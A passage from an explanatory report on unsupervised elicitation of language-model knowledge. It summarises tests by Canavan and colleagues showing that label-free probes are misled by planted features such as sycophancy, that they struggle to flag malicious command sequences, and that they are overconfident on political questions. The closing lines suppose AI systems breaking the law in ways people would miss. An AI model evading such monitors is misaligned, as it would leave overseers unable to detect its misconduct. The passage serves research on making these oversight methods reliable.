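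Of the changes described here, only cluster normalisation was put through the full set of distractor and prompt tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues published closely related tests in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), which also summarises the project behind the earlier results on political leaning and toxicity. They planted features in solutions to school mathematics problems by varying the punctuation, the tense or the presence of sycophancy independently of whether the solution was correct. Performance fell with the most salient of these features, much as it had with "Banana" and "Shed".

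Canavan and colleagues also tried two repairs of their own. The first trains a probe simultaneously on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The second takes a weighted sum of many probes, either random ones or principal components. A weighted sum of principal components avoided the political-leaning distractor but did not work on the online comments. The new methods sometimes beat the older ones, but none of the methods they tested was reliable across all their challenges.

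Two of those challenges go beyond the checks by Farquhar and colleagues. The first tests whether methods can recognise malicious sequences of computer commands when 50%, 99% or all of the training examples are safe. Label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length, and often got worse as the share of safe examples rose. The second mixes mathematics with political questions that have no factual answer, on which a good method's predictions should be uncertain. Many methods' predictions were at least as confident on politics as on mathematics, and some methods had just learned to tell the two subjects apart. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture is unrealistic and may have made that mistake more likely.

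They recommend building such problems into the datasets used to evaluate new methods, because failures may otherwise go unnoticed. A label-free method is most useful where nobody knows the right answers, but without those answers nobody can measure its accuracy. If developers relied on one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, they might not learn that it didn't work until after a catastrophic failure.
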